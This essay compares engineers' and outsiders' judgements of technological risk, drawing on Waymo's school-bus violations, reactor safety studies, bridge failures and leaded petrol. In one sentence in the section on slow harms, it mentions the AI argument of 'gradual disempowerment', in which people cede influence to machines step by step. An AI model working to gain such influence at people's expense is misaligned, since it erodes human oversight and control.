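# Engineers and outsiders as judges of technological risk

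## Engineers, outsiders and the meaning of technological risk

Technological risk is the possibility that something people have made, such as a bridge, a reactor, a pesticide or a computer program, will do harm. People who build and run a technology often judge this risk differently from people who live with it. Researchers have studied the difference since the late 1960s and still disagree about its cause. The cause matters in deciding who should approve the use of a technology and who may order an end to it.

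From August 2025, driverless taxis in Austin, Texas, repeatedly broke state law by driving past school buses that had stopped, with red lights flashing, to let children on or off. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the taxis, wrote on 5 November that it had updated the software to fix the problem. Five more violations followed. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the school district's lawyer demanded on 20 November that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. The company "did not agree with our risk assessment and respectfully declined to stop operating", the district's police chief said in WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025). By the middle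 of January the count had reached 24. In FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, a Waymo spokesperson responded that the company's vehicles have "12x fewer crashes involving injuries to pedestrians" than human benchmarks. The district's assistant police chief acknowledged that 24 was few compared with the more than 7,000 violations his department had issued to vehicles of all kinds. But he added that about 98% of the people who received one in the first semester did not receive a second.

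Both sides could have had their figures right, because the spokesperson was counting injuries and the police officer was counting repeat offences. A fleet of cars that all run the same software can keep repeating an offence long after most motorists would have learned from one fine.

### Insiders, outsiders and slow harm

An insider is someone who designs, builds or runs a technology, or who is paid by an organisation that does. An outsider is anyone else. Waymo's programmers are insiders, and so is its spokesperson, even if the spokesperson has never written code.

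"Outsider" covers three groups with little in common, namely the lay public, workers whom the technology affects, and independent experts. All three, or something close to them, appear in Austin. Parents judged Waymo's cars by their own experience of driving near schools. The school district's transport staff dealt with the hazard in their work. They had cameras on all 519 buses, and in December they lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test. The violations continued afterwards. The independent experts were federal investigators. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes how one of the cars stopped for a bus on 12 January and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker replied "No", and the car drove on. Five other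 vehicles passed the same bus, and nobody crashed.

An argument that works against one of these groups can fail against another. Engineers can fairly tell a parent that they know the machine better. That reply is weaker against transport staff who have months of video of the machine going wrong, and it fails against an investigator with the same training as the engineer. If the engineer and the investigator disagree, something else must explain it, perhaps who employs them or what each set out to measure. A finding that "experts" and "the public" differ is therefore weak evidence of how engineers compare with workers or with rival experts.

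The Austin case is easy in one respect, because every violation was recorded on video. Slow harm is harder to see, because it builds up in small steps over years and no single failure reveals it. In *Cultural and Sociotechnical Values*, the anthropologist Adams (1991) retells an example from the history of water supply. On the advice of physicians, cities reduced cholera by removing sewage from populated areas. The sewage went into water that people also drank, so other specialists added chlorine, which virtually eliminated typhoid. Each step met its design criteria, but the resulting system did little to stop heavy metals and exotic chemicals, and wetlands and natural waters slowly deteriorated.

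Outsiders are not automatically better at judging harm of this kind. Adams himself observes that the public worries far more about an unlikely nuclear disaster than about the known and substantial illness and death caused by coal-fired power stations and coal mining.

### Hazard, probability, consequence and acceptability

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "risk". Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, separates four common senses. If a smoker has a 10% chance of lung cancer, people may use "risk" to mean the cancer, the smoking or the 10% chance. Risk analysts usually use a fourth sense, the expected harm, which they calculate by multiplying each possible harm by its probability and adding the results. An operation with a 1% chance of an accident that kills five people and a 2% chance of one that kills one person has an expected toll of 0.01 × 5 + 0.02 ×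 1 = 0.07 deaths.

It helps to distinguish hazard, probability, consequence and acceptability. The hazard is the source of possible harm, which in Austin is a car that does not stay stopped for a school bus. The probability is the chance that the hazard leads to a given harm, and the consequence is that harm and its size. Acceptability is a different sort of question, about whether anyone ought to put up with the hazard and on what terms.

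Engineers can investigate a hazard, its probability and its consequences. Hansson argues that even correct answers to these questions do not settle whether a risk is acceptable. A 1 in 1,000 chance that 1,000 people die and a 1 in 10 chance that ten people die both have an expected toll of one death. Someone who puts preventing catastrophes first will still think the rare large accident is worse, and no measurement could show that they are mistaken. The expected toll also leaves out who gains and who suffers. Hansson notes that it makes a moral difference whether someone seeking a fortune exposes themselves or somebody else to danger, though the expected harm may be identical.

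Ross and Athanassoulis, in *The Social Nature of Engineering and Its Implications for Risk Taking*, make the same point by asking who decides on the risk, who bears the possible harm and who may benefit. They compare ordinary driving with a man who plays Russian roulette on an unknowing victim. Driving endangers many more people, but nearly everyone benefits from it and agrees that modern life needs it, and road users share the danger. The roulette player's victim gets nothing and never agreed to the risk. In Austin, Waymo made the decision, and schoolchildren bore the danger at the bus stop. The benefits went to the company, its passengers and, if the injury figures hold, pedestrians across the city. The district could accept those figures and still object to how the danger and benefits were distributed.

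This leaves engineers with much authority, since a value judgement that rests on false facts is a poor one. Where people already share the relevant values, as most do about cars, the remaining dispute may be almost entirely technical. Part of the Austin dispute was about a technical question, whether the software update had worked. Later in 2026 the US road safety regulator opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to answer it. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, in The Straits Times, reports the regulator as saying that most of the incidents came after Waymo declared the remedy complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. The outsiders' doubts in November 2025 about whether the update worked had been sound.

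Decision theorists speak of a decision "under risk" when the probabilities are known, as in roulette, and of a decision "under uncertainty" when they are not. Hansson compares a new technology to an unexplored jungle, where some dangers have no known probability and others have not been identified. He calls the mistake of treating this jungle as a casino the "tuxedo syndrome", and analysts who make it may believe they have measured the danger when they have not. A new design has no accident record, so its makers must estimate the risk, for instance by probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the failure probabilities of a system's parts.

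An expert's estimate of a danger can be wrong, and the chance of that is part of the danger. Hansson imagines experts who put the probability that a therapeutic micro-organism will turn virulent at 1 in 100 million. Suppose, for illustration, that a manager sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that the experts have made a serious mistake, in which case the true probability is 1 in 100. The manager's overall probability is then about 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000, which is a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from doubt about the experts. Hansson suggests that on some occasions when experts complain that the public is irrational, the public has been focusing on this doubt while the experts focused on their estimate.

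Hansson does not think every vague fear deserves a hearing. In 1969 the journal *Nature* printed a letter warning that "polywater", a supposed new form of water, might convert all the natural water on Earth. Polywater turned out not to exist, which researchers could not have discovered if they had heeded the warning. Hansson would take unknown dangers seriously mainly where acting is clearly more uncertain than not acting and the proposal is new. He gives more weight to effects with no known limit in space or time, and to interference with a complex system, such as the atmosphere, that may not recover. He offers these criteria as aids to judgement, without a formula for combining them.

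### A salaried profession with a duty to the public

If the acceptability of a risk is partly a moral matter, it makes a difference to whom engineers owe their loyalty. Engineers were slow to adopt a duty to put the public first. In 1877 the secretary of the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) proposed a resolution that it would be unprofessional for engineers to stay in a job after their employers overruled them on serious risks to life and property. The board voted it down. According to Hoke (2007), the society's general counsel, the members believed that no respectable engineer would let business outweigh the public welfare, and some took the proposal as an affront. The society's first code, in 1914, had six articles on clients and fellow engineers and none on the public. The electrical engineers' code of 1912 went further, as Luegenbiehl and Davis (1992) point out in *Engineering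 Codes of Ethics*, by requiring an engineer to treat the protection of a client's or employer's interest as his first professional obligation. ASCE's board did not adopt the duty to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public" until 1976.

By the early twentieth century most American engineers were employees. The historian Edwin Layton's *The Revolt of the Engineers* (1971) centers on the resulting conflict between the independence engineers claim as professionals, like doctors or lawyers, and the loyalty they owe their firms as employees. His article *Frederick Haynes Newell and the Revolt of the Engineers* describes one man's attempt to end that conflict. Newell, the first director of the federal Reclamation Service, which built dams and irrigation works in the arid West, lost his post in 1914 and set out to unite the profession. He held that a man who takes orders from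 an employer is no longer a professional, a standard that excluded most of his colleagues. The association he came to lead grew from 2,300 members to 20,000 between January 1919 and September 1920. Within a few years it had shrunk to 5,000, in part because younger engineers were by then better off.

Newell wanted engineers to be free of their employers so that they could plan society themselves, and Layton describes Newell's conviction that "the engineer knows best". Engineers who are independent of their employers may therefore still not listen to outsiders. Kline (2008), in *From Progressivism to Engineering Studies*, reports that Layton's book remains prominent, but that later work on class, gender and politics has revised and extended its account of how engineering became a profession.

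The strain itself continued after Newell's death. Luegenbiehl and Davis open with Robert Lund, vice-president for engineering at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets of the space shuttle *Challenger*. In January 1986 he and his engineers recommended against a launch in near-freezing weather. His boss asked him to think like a manager rather than an engineer, and he changed his mind. The shuttle exploded the next morning, killing all seven people aboard.

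Today's codes openly rank the two loyalties. ASCE (2014) says that faithfulness to a client must never conflict with the duty to the public. The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) requires engineers to notify their employer and "such other authority as may be appropriate" if their judgement is overruled in circumstances that endanger life or property. They must also withdraw from a project if the client insists on plans that breach engineering standards, which comes close to what ASCE's board rejected in 1877. The code also requires them to act as "faithful agents or trustees" and to keep the employer's technical information confidential unless the law or the code permits disclosure.

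Such clauses may not change conduct much. Luegenbiehl and Davis observed in 1992 that engineering societies generally did not enforce their codes and that most engineers had no licence that could be revoked. The clauses also suit sudden danger better than slow harm, because slow harm may never produce a moment when somebody overrules an engineer. The provision most relevant to slow harm concerns sustainable development and future generations. According to NSPE's *History of the Code of Ethics for Engineers*, the society introduced it in 2006 with the words "shall strive to adhere" and revised it in 2007; engineers now "are encouraged to adhere".

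### The study of risk and four views of the disagreement

The formal study of risk began in the late 1960s, when, according to Hansson, growing public concern about new technologies brought engineers, natural scientists and social scientists together in a new field, risk analysis. The field tried to give managers and regulators the exact knowledge they wanted. As their standard method, researchers who studied public attitudes asked people how severe various dangers were, called the answers "subjective risk", and compared them with calculated expected harms, which they called "objective risk".

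The method has a built-in presumption about who is mistaken. Some of this presumption remains in *Risk*, the Engineering Council's guidance, under which British engineers are to inform the public about "actual levels of risk" and help prevent misconceptions. They are also to consult local communities and look beyond purely technical considerations, so the profession's official position is less one-sided than that phrase suggests. Hansson sees a wide gap between experts and the public as a failure in the division of intellectual labour, and he warns against assuming that the failure always lies with those who distrust the experts.

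There are four competing views of the gap between engineers' and outsiders' judgments of technological risk, and more than one may hold in the same case. One is that engineers judge risk best because they understand the machine and can work out how it fails. Critics reply that engineers inside firms underrate slow harms because their jobs, and their beliefs about what an engineer is and does, draw their attention elsewhere. Other writers argue that any group that lives with a danger, whether engineers or the public, gradually stops noticing it. A fourth view ties confidence to a person's distance from the work. An example is the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's "certainty trough", his claim that committed users of a technology doubt it less than either its makers or its opponents do.

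## The case for trusting the engineer's judgement

Engineers know how a machine works and where it is likely to break, so they have a strong claim to be heard on its dangers. Their defenders also argue that engineers learn from their mistakes more reliably than most people and can estimate the chance of accidents that have not yet happened.

### Florman's answer to the critics

In the decades after the Second World War, several prominent writers described technology as a threat in its own right. According to the lecture notes *Samuel Florman, In Praise of Technology*, the French thinker Jacques Ellul used the word "technique" for all deliberate, rational and efficient organisation, and held that it had become an uncontrollable monster. Samuel Florman, an American civil engineer, attacked Ellul, Lewis Mumford, Charles Reich, Theodore Roszak and René Dubos in *The Existential Pleasures of Engineering*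 (1976), according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nonfiction* (1995).

In *Sampler*, a selection of passages from his books, Florman calls the idea of a ruling technical elite a myth. Engineers do not make the laws or have the money, so he thinks it makes little sense to accuse them of forcing machines on an unwilling public. He also does not accept that life was safer before large-scale technology, and points to advancing deserts, vanishing game, silting harbours and the perpetual wars that followed.

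Florman argues that engineers can nearly always add another safety feature, but each one costs money. Their work would be easier, he writes, if their fellow citizens clearly stipulated that safety should come first whatever the cost, "but the people do not say this". An engineer who leaves some danger in a design is therefore making a trade that the public has also made. Florman calls his outlook the "tragic view" of technology. People who hold it know that accidents will eventually happen and choose to go on building. He has little patience for people who enjoy the benefits of technology but refuse any responsibility for its consequences.

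The claim that engineers are powerless clears them of much of the blame, but it also implies that a finished product may reflect a budget or a deadline that somebody else set. The *Challenger* engineers judged the cold correctly, and the shuttle flew anyway. Florman also concedes that engineers put their faith somewhat unthinkingly in "efficiency" and "progress" for a century, and that, like everyone else, they grow drowsy when there is no crisis.

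### Petroski on design improved by failure

Henry Petroski, a professor of civil engineering and history at Duke University who died in 2023, argued that good designers start by asking how a thing could fail, and that they find the best answers in past failures. *Success Through Failure* (Petroski, 2013) follows this idea through nearly a century of suspension bridges.

In the mid-nineteenth century, railways needed to cross wide gorges. Wind had already blown down many suspension bridges, and British engineers concluded that the type could not carry trains. They turned to other designs, which were often ruinously expensive. John Roebling, a German-born American, studied the same collapses and decided instead to stop the wind from moving the deck. He made the deck heavy, stiffened it with trusses and steadied it with extra cables. His Niagara bridge of the 1850s carried trains and withstood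 heavy winds, and his Brooklyn Bridge, completed in 1883, used the same principles.

Later designers admired and copied the Brooklyn Bridge but left out its precautions. The Williamsburg Bridge of 1903 had no stay cables. The George Washington Bridge of 1931 had no stiffening truss, and its main span of 3,500 feet was almost double the previous record. It was stable because its deck and cables were so heavy that wind could hardly move them. Engineers then copied its slender look in narrow two-lane bridges that lacked its weight. In 1939 the decks of the Bronx-Whitestone Bridge in New York and the Deer Isle Bridge in Maine began to ripple in the wind. Engineers disagreed about the cause and the cure, but none seems to have feared a collapse. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in 1940 and rippled in the same way for four months. Then it began to twist, and it fell within hours.

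Petroski gives outsiders a reason to trust engineers, but also a reason to consider how long ago the last disaster was, because engineers are most careful soon after one. In an interview with Faith & Leadership, he described a pattern in which a major bridge fails about every 30 years, roughly the length of an engineer's career. One explanation is that the people who remember the last collapse retire, and their successors have known only bridges that stand. He admitted that nobody had turned the pattern into a predictive model. He made the same point about ships in a lecture that Northwestern University (2012) reported. If the *Titanic* had missed its iceberg, rival companies would have built larger ships with the same weak bulkheads and fewer lifeboats, because years of safe crossings would have counted as proof that the design was sound.

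Engineers also catch many errors before anyone builds anything. They conventionally set out calculations so that a colleague can follow them. In Petroski's example, a designer sizes a bridge for loads of 50,000 pounds until a colleague asks whether some trucks will weigh more. Outsiders never hear about most of these corrections, so the failures they do hear about give them a somewhat unfair picture of the profession.

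### Starr's attempt to measure what people accept

Florman said that the public had never asked for safety regardless of what it had to give up. In a 1969 paper in *Science*, Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, had proposed inferring from people's behaviour what trade-offs they accepted. This approach, which economists call revealed preference, treats what people have put up with as evidence of what they find tolerable.

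In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen (1975) describe Starr's method and then test it. Starr assumed that national accident records show consistent patterns of death from technologies in public use, and that the preferences behind those patterns last long enough to support predictions. He estimated each activity's risk of death and its benefit in dollars per person. With conventional electricity, for example, he counted four deaths a year per million-kilowatt power station. He then plotted risk against benefit, with one curve for voluntary activities, such as hunting and skiing, and another for involuntary ones.

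Starr concluded from the gap between the two curves that the public would accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. By his estimate, people who tolerate a yearly chance of death of 1 in 10,000 from a sport would accept a chance of only about 1 in 10 million from a power station that brought them the same benefit. He also proposed that acceptable risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, and that people judge other dangers against the risk of death from disease.

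Such a rule would let engineers decide whether a new plant's risk was acceptable without depending on the mood of a public meeting. They would calculate the risk and compare it with the level that society had already accepted for a similar benefit.

Otway and Cohen reanalysed Starr's own data, and the rule did not hold up well. The involuntary curve rested on four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so he placed that point arbitrarily. Without it, the best fit had involuntary risk rising with about the sixth power of benefit, and voluntary risk with the power of 1.8. Lines with such different slopes cross, so the gap between them depends on the level of benefit at which one measures it. Otway and Cohen called any single factor for that gap speculative.

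Starr's estimates of benefit were just as unreliable. He valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year, based on what the economy might lose without it. Otway and Cohen showed that a different but reasonable method gave about $100. If acceptable risk rises with the cube of benefit, as Starr proposed, that tenfold difference changes the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000, which is as large as the effect he was trying to measure.

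Starr attached caveats to his results, and Otway and Cohen thought that other people were relying on the numbers more than he did. They agreed with him that personal control and the chance to avoid a danger altogether are important to whether people accept a risk. Psychologists later studied this more directly by asking experts and laypeople to rank risks. An engineer who compares a reactor with a ski slope by deaths alone ignores how far people can control or avoid each danger, a difference that Starr, himself an engineer, put at the centre of his paper.

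### From failed parts to a failed plant

Starr's method needed accident records. Probabilistic risk assessment doesn't need them for the plant as a whole, because it can use the records of parts such as pumps and valves. Analysts use two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from an initial fault, such as a burst pipe, and follows what could happen next. A fault tree starts from an unwanted result, such as the loss of cooling, and works backwards to everything that could cause it.

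An imaginary plant needs emergency cooling after a pipe bursts. It has two pumps, and either can do the job alone. Each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing when the operators need it. Cooling fails only if both pumps fail, so the analyst joins them with an "and" gate and multiplies 0.01 by 0.01 to get 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, the plant loses its cooling in an emergency about once in 10 million years.

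However, both pumps draw on one electricity supply, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. Cooling therefore fails if the supply fails *or* both pumps fail. An "or" gate roughly adds the probabilities, giving 0.001 + 0.0001 = 0.0011, or about 1 in 900. Cooling is eleven times as likely to fail as the first calculation suggested, and nearly all the risk comes from the supply, which that calculation left out. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one event disables several parts that were supposed to back each other up.

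The tree also helps an engineer decide what to change.

| Arrangement | Chance that cooling fails when needed |
|---|---|
| Two pumps, power never fails | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two pumps, one shared supply | about 1 in 900 |
| Three pumps, one shared supply | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Two pumps, each with its own supply | about 1 in 8,300 |

A third pump costs money and achieves almost nothing, whereas a second, separate power supply makes the cooling about nine times more reliable. An outsider who worried about the pumps would have been broadly right about the danger but would probably have bought the third pump.

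The method's weakness is that an analyst must think of a shared cause before adding it to the tree. A power cable is easy to spot, but Hansson mentions less obvious causes, such as faulty maintenance that affects two safety valves alike, or heat from another failing component that disables both. If even one pump failure in ten came from a maintenance error that disabled both pumps, the chance of losing both would rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900, even with a perfect power supply. Hansson thinks no one can identify all such links in practice, so he values fault trees for finding weak points but doubts they can give the total risk of a complex plant.

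### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

The method had its most public test in nuclear power. In 1957 a government study of a severe reactor accident estimated 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Atomic Energy Commission polled experts on how likely such an accident was and settled on about one in a million per reactor per year. The commission admitted that no one knew or would ever know the true figure.

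Fifteen years later the commission paid for a proper calculation. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led a team of 60 people for three years to produce the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400 after its report number. The team built event trees for thousands of possible accidents and used fault trees to estimate how often each safety system would fail. They put the chance of a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts, at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. This meant a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt each year across the 100 reactors they expected the United States to have by about 1980.

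The team calculated that most meltdowns would kill nobody outside the plant. They put the chance that any of the 100 reactors would kill 1,000 people in a given year at one in a million, about the same as the chance of a meteorite striking a populated area. They expressly left the decision about what level of risk was acceptable to a broader segment of society.

Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over reactor regulation, asked for an outside review. The physicist Harold Lewis chaired a panel of seven that included past critics and defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the study "a conscientious and honest effort", judged its basic method sound, and wanted regulators to use the method more. But they could not tell whether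 the core-melt figure was too high or too low, and they were certain that Rasmussen's team had understated the margin of error.

Some mistakes made reactors look too safe. The team had handled common-cause failures inadequately, and the panel did not believe that fires and earthquakes added as little to the risk as the team claimed. Other mistakes made reactors look too dangerous. Nobody knew how to quantify operators' ability to improvise, as the staff of the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had done during a fire in 1975. The panel saw no way to balance the two kinds of error. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that analysts could use the method to show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience had already established.

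The panel most harshly criticized the executive summary, the part that politicians and the public read. The summary described the report poorly and played down the uncertainty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission responded to Lewis's panel by withdrawing any past endorsement of the summary. According to a history by the commission, the authors presented their low probabilities with a confidence that hid how uncertain the estimates were.

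The study ranked dangers better than it measured them. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed heavily to the risk, while regulators worried more about a large burst pipe. Lewis and colleagues complained that the commission had not changed its priorities to match. Six months later, in March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water drained away, operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling, and much of the core melted. This was a small leak made worse by human error, and the engineers' analysis had been a better guide to such dangers than the regulators' priorities.

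### Core melts since 1975

Half a century of operation offers a rough check on the figure of 1 in 20,000. American power reactors have now run for about 5,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). At the rate Rasmussen's team estimated, the expected number of core melts in that time is 0.25, and the chance of at least one is roughly 22%. There has been one, at Three Mile Island. That is compatible with both the estimate and a rate ten times higher, so one accident is too few to tell which is right. At 1 in 2,000, the expected number is 2.5, and the chance of no more than one is still about 29%.

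The world total looks worse for the estimate. Power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years and have had five severe core melts: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. That is about 1 per 4,000 reactor-years, or five times the estimated rate. But Rasmussen's team studied only American water-cooled reactors. Chernobyl's reactor was a Soviet design that used graphite to sustain the reaction and lacked the kind of containment building that American plants have. Including smaller melts in early gas-cooled and experimental reactors would raise the count further, but those melts are even weaker evidence about the plants that Rasmussen's team studied.

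Fukushima is harder to set aside, because its boiling-water reactors belonged to a family that the study covered. A tsunami flooded the plant and knocked out the power that the cooling systems needed. The three meltdowns had one cause, so counting them as three independent accidents exaggerates how much they prove. They also show why Lewis's panel had worried about common causes and earthquakes, since the plant lost a shared power supply, as in the imaginary plant but on a much larger scale.

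Reactors also change over time. Rasmussen's team warned against multiplying their figure by 1,000 to predict accidents among the 1,000 reactors some people expected by 2000, because later plants would differ and would probably be safer. The same warning applies to testing the figure against later plants. Hansson adds that most reactor types have never had a serious accident, so no one can work out an accident rate for them from experience. Sorting reactors by design makes the comparison fairer but leaves too few accidents to estimate a rate.

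Even the count of core melts can lag behind events. The article *WASH-1400* (1981), in the journal *Nuclear Technology*, compared operating experience with the study and argued that the core-melt estimate could not be too low. Nobody had yet looked inside the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island. Engineers lowered the first camera into it in 1982 and needed several more years to establish how much of the core had melted.

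### Alarms that weakened on study

Defenders of engineers can also point to fears that faded, such as the extreme case of polywater. Hansson reports another case, in which some physicists feared that switching on more powerful particle accelerators might create a form of matter that would absorb every atom of the Earth. They set the fear aside because particles from space, with energies as high or higher, have always struck the planet. The physicists, who understood the machines, both raised the question and found the evidence that answered it.

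In 1974 a group of molecular biologists, several of whom were learning to splice genes from one organism into another, publicly asked colleagues to hold off from certain experiments with recombinant DNA. They feared that a common gut bacterium might acquire genes for a toxin, antibiotic resistance or cancer, and then escape. The following year researchers met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under strict containment. The US government issued rules in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years, as tests suggested that the weakened laboratory strains survived poorly outside and the feared epidemics failed to appear. The insiders' later reassurance carries more weight because they had raised the alarm before any outsider could have, despite their strong interest in continuing the research.

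The fear of power lines started outside the electricity industry, and research has not fully settled it. In 1979 epidemiologists in Denver reported that children who had died of cancer were more likely to have lived near power lines that carried high currents. Later research weakened most of the suspected links between these magnetic fields and disease, but one remains. Children in the small number of homes with the strongest fields seem to develop leukaemia somewhat more often. Even these fields are weak, and laboratory work has not found a convincing way for them to cause cancer. The association is still unexplained, and may come from the way researchers chose their subjects or from something else about the homes. An engineer can fairly say that any danger is small, but not that research has ruled it out.

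These cases are a reason to study a warning before acting on it. They are weak evidence about how often warnings are false, because anyone could respond with a list of warnings that came true, such as those about asbestos.

### When engineers can learn from failure

Petroski's method works only if people can learn from failure, which requires four things. They must be able to see the failure and trace it to a cause. Enough people, money and public patience must remain afterward for someone to use the lesson. And the failure must come soon enough for the designers to correct what they are still building.

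Bridges meet these conditions fairly well. Petroski told Faith & Leadership that nobody can cover up a collapsed bridge. Commercial aviation meets them better than perhaps any other technology. A crash is public within hours. Investigators recover the flight recorders and wreckage to look for a cause, and regulators can then order a repair to every aircraft of the same type. Because thousands of similar aircraft fly every day, a hidden weakness tends to show up within a few years. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air within three months of each other. British investigators put another Comet in a tank of water and raised and lowered its cabin pressure until the metal split. They identified fatigue cracks as the cause, and designers of later jets used that finding.

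American air travel has become much safer since the 1970s. In 1975 Rasmussen's team, seeking a comparison for reactor risks, estimated that an air crash would kill 100 or more people in the United States once every two years. After November 2001 the country went more than twenty years without such a crash, though there would have been about ten at the earlier rate. People had some reason to distrust aviation engineers in the 1970s, but they have had less with each decade since.

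Reactors fit the conditions less well, since severe accidents are too rare for engineers to learn from them often and too harmful to cause on purpose. For some of the harm, the conditions hardly hold at all. Rasmussen's team estimated the effects of a release so large that a given reactor had a one in a million chance of causing it in any year. Among the ten million people exposed, it would cause about 170 extra cancers a year, on top of about 17,000 that would occur anyway. The team expected that nobody would be able to detect this 1% increase, which would be spread over decades. Engineers could therefore never have checked their calculation by counting the deaths afterwards.

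## The case that engineers inside firms underrate slow harms

If nobody can count the victims of a technology, its engineers never learn of their mistakes the way they would from a collapsed bridge. Critics argue that engineers inside firms therefore tend to underestimate the danger. The argument rests on how firms and governments divide up work, so it could hold even in a firm where everyone was competent and well-meaning.

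### How a harm comes to be nobody's job

Engineers work to a specification, a list of what a product must do and the limits it must meet. *Understanding Technological Failure* (Ermer, 2008) uses a similar definition of design, in which engineers devise and evaluate specifications for things that achieve stated objectives within stated constraints. A pump that moves enough water, fits the space and stays within budget meets its specification even if it harms the river downstream. Engineers will test the pump for leaks because a leak would count as a failure, but they have no such reason to test the river.

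A harm outside the specification may be no one's responsibility. Designers answer for how a product performs, sales staff for how well it sells, and regulators for whatever the law names. In Adams's history of city water, one group of specialists removed the sewage and another added the chlorine, but no one was responsible for watching the wetlands.

Each product's share of the harm may also be too small to worry anyone. Suppose a healthy body can get rid of 100 micrograms of some poison a day and stores anything beyond that. A regulator approves any product that adds 10 micrograms a day or less. Twelve companies each sell a product that adds 9, so all twelve pass. Together they add 108 micrograms a day, and the body stores 8 of them. After a month it holds 240 micrograms, which a doctor might not notice, but after ten years it holds about 29,000.

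Any of the twelve companies could stop the build-up by withdrawing its product, which would bring the total down to 99. But so could any of the other eleven, and none has a reason to go first. A limit on the total would solve the problem if somebody were responsible for measuring the total. Some writers on AI make a similar argument about "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence by handing work over to machines in many small steps.

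The people who suffer from a slow harm are usually not the people who profit from the product. Ermer observes that under any political system, those in control have a strong incentive to place the risks of technology on people with little representation. An engineer who wants to protect strangers has to ask the firm to spend money that will bring in no income.

Finally, for much of the twentieth century a company could sell a new substance until somebody proved it was harmful. Proving a slow harm can take decades, compared with perhaps weeks for a sudden one, and critics may need measurements that nobody has made because it was nobody's job.

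Firms can keep their engineers from underrating slow harms. *Managing Technological Hazards*, a chapter in a National Academies volume, describes a "shadow government" of health and safety rules inside American corporations. Some of these rules go beyond the law, and a committed firm may enforce its own rules more easily than a government could. The case that engineers underrate slow harms is therefore strongest for harms that no one inside the firm is assigned to study.

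### A cure for engine knock

Tetraethyl lead, the additive in leaded petrol, solved an engineering problem that Charles Kettering, who ran research at General Motors, explained in the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925). Car engines of the time turned only about 5% of the energy in petrol into useful work. Engineers could raise that by compressing the fuel and air more before the spark. Under a full load, however, the compressed mixture burned 60 or 70 times too fast, and the engine "knocked".

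GM's researchers spent years looking for a fuel additive that would stop engine knock. Iodine and several other substances worked. On 9 December 1921, in Dayton, Ohio, they tried tetraethyl lead. Kovarik (*How a Classic Occupational Disease Became an International Public Health Disaster*, 2005) reports that two to four grams were enough for a gallon of petrol and cost about a penny. Thomas Midgley, who led the search, calculated in 1923 that GM could capture a fifth of the petrol market and earn about $36 million a year.

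Scientists outside the company were already worried. According to *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985), the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the Public Health Service in October 1922 that lead dust would probably hang in the air near the ground on busy streets. A senior official there advised against experiments because he thought they might take a year and ordinary use of the fuel would show whether it was dangerous.

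In December the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked the chairman of the chemical company DuPont whether anyone had considered the public's health. Midgley, answering for the companies, wrote that the question had received "very serious consideration", although nobody had taken any experimental data. He was still confident that the average street would have too little lead for anyone to detect.

Midgley probably understood the new fuel better than anyone else, but his prediction was about dust and lungs, which he had not studied. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923. The Public Health Service had no money for a study and no legal power over the product. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson later pointed out that the government would have had full authority if petrol had been a food.

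The Bureau of Mines studied the exhaust from leaded gasoline, but GM paid for the work. By the late summer of 1924, the contract gave the Ethyl Corporation, which GM and its partners had set up to sell the additive, a veto over what the government's scientists published. Bureau staff avoided the word "lead" even in internal letters, in case one leaked to the newspapers.

### The deaths at Bayway

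In late October 1924, workers making tetraethyl lead at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate and convulse. A supervisor there suggested that the men "probably went insane because they worked too hard". Rosner and Markowitz count five deaths within days and 35 severe poisonings among 49 men, while Kovarik puts the deaths at seven. Other men had also died at a DuPont plant in New Jersey and at GM's site in Dayton.

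The companies blamed the victims for ignoring instructions. Midgley, who had spent part of the previous year recovering from lead poisoning, washed his hands in a clear fluid in front of reporters to show that brief contact was harmless. The Bureau of Mines then released its preliminary results and called the danger of lead building up in the streets "seemingly remote". Critics replied that the bureau had kept its animals in well-ventilated cages and had not let dust collect in them. New York, Philadelphia and several other places banned the fuel anyway.

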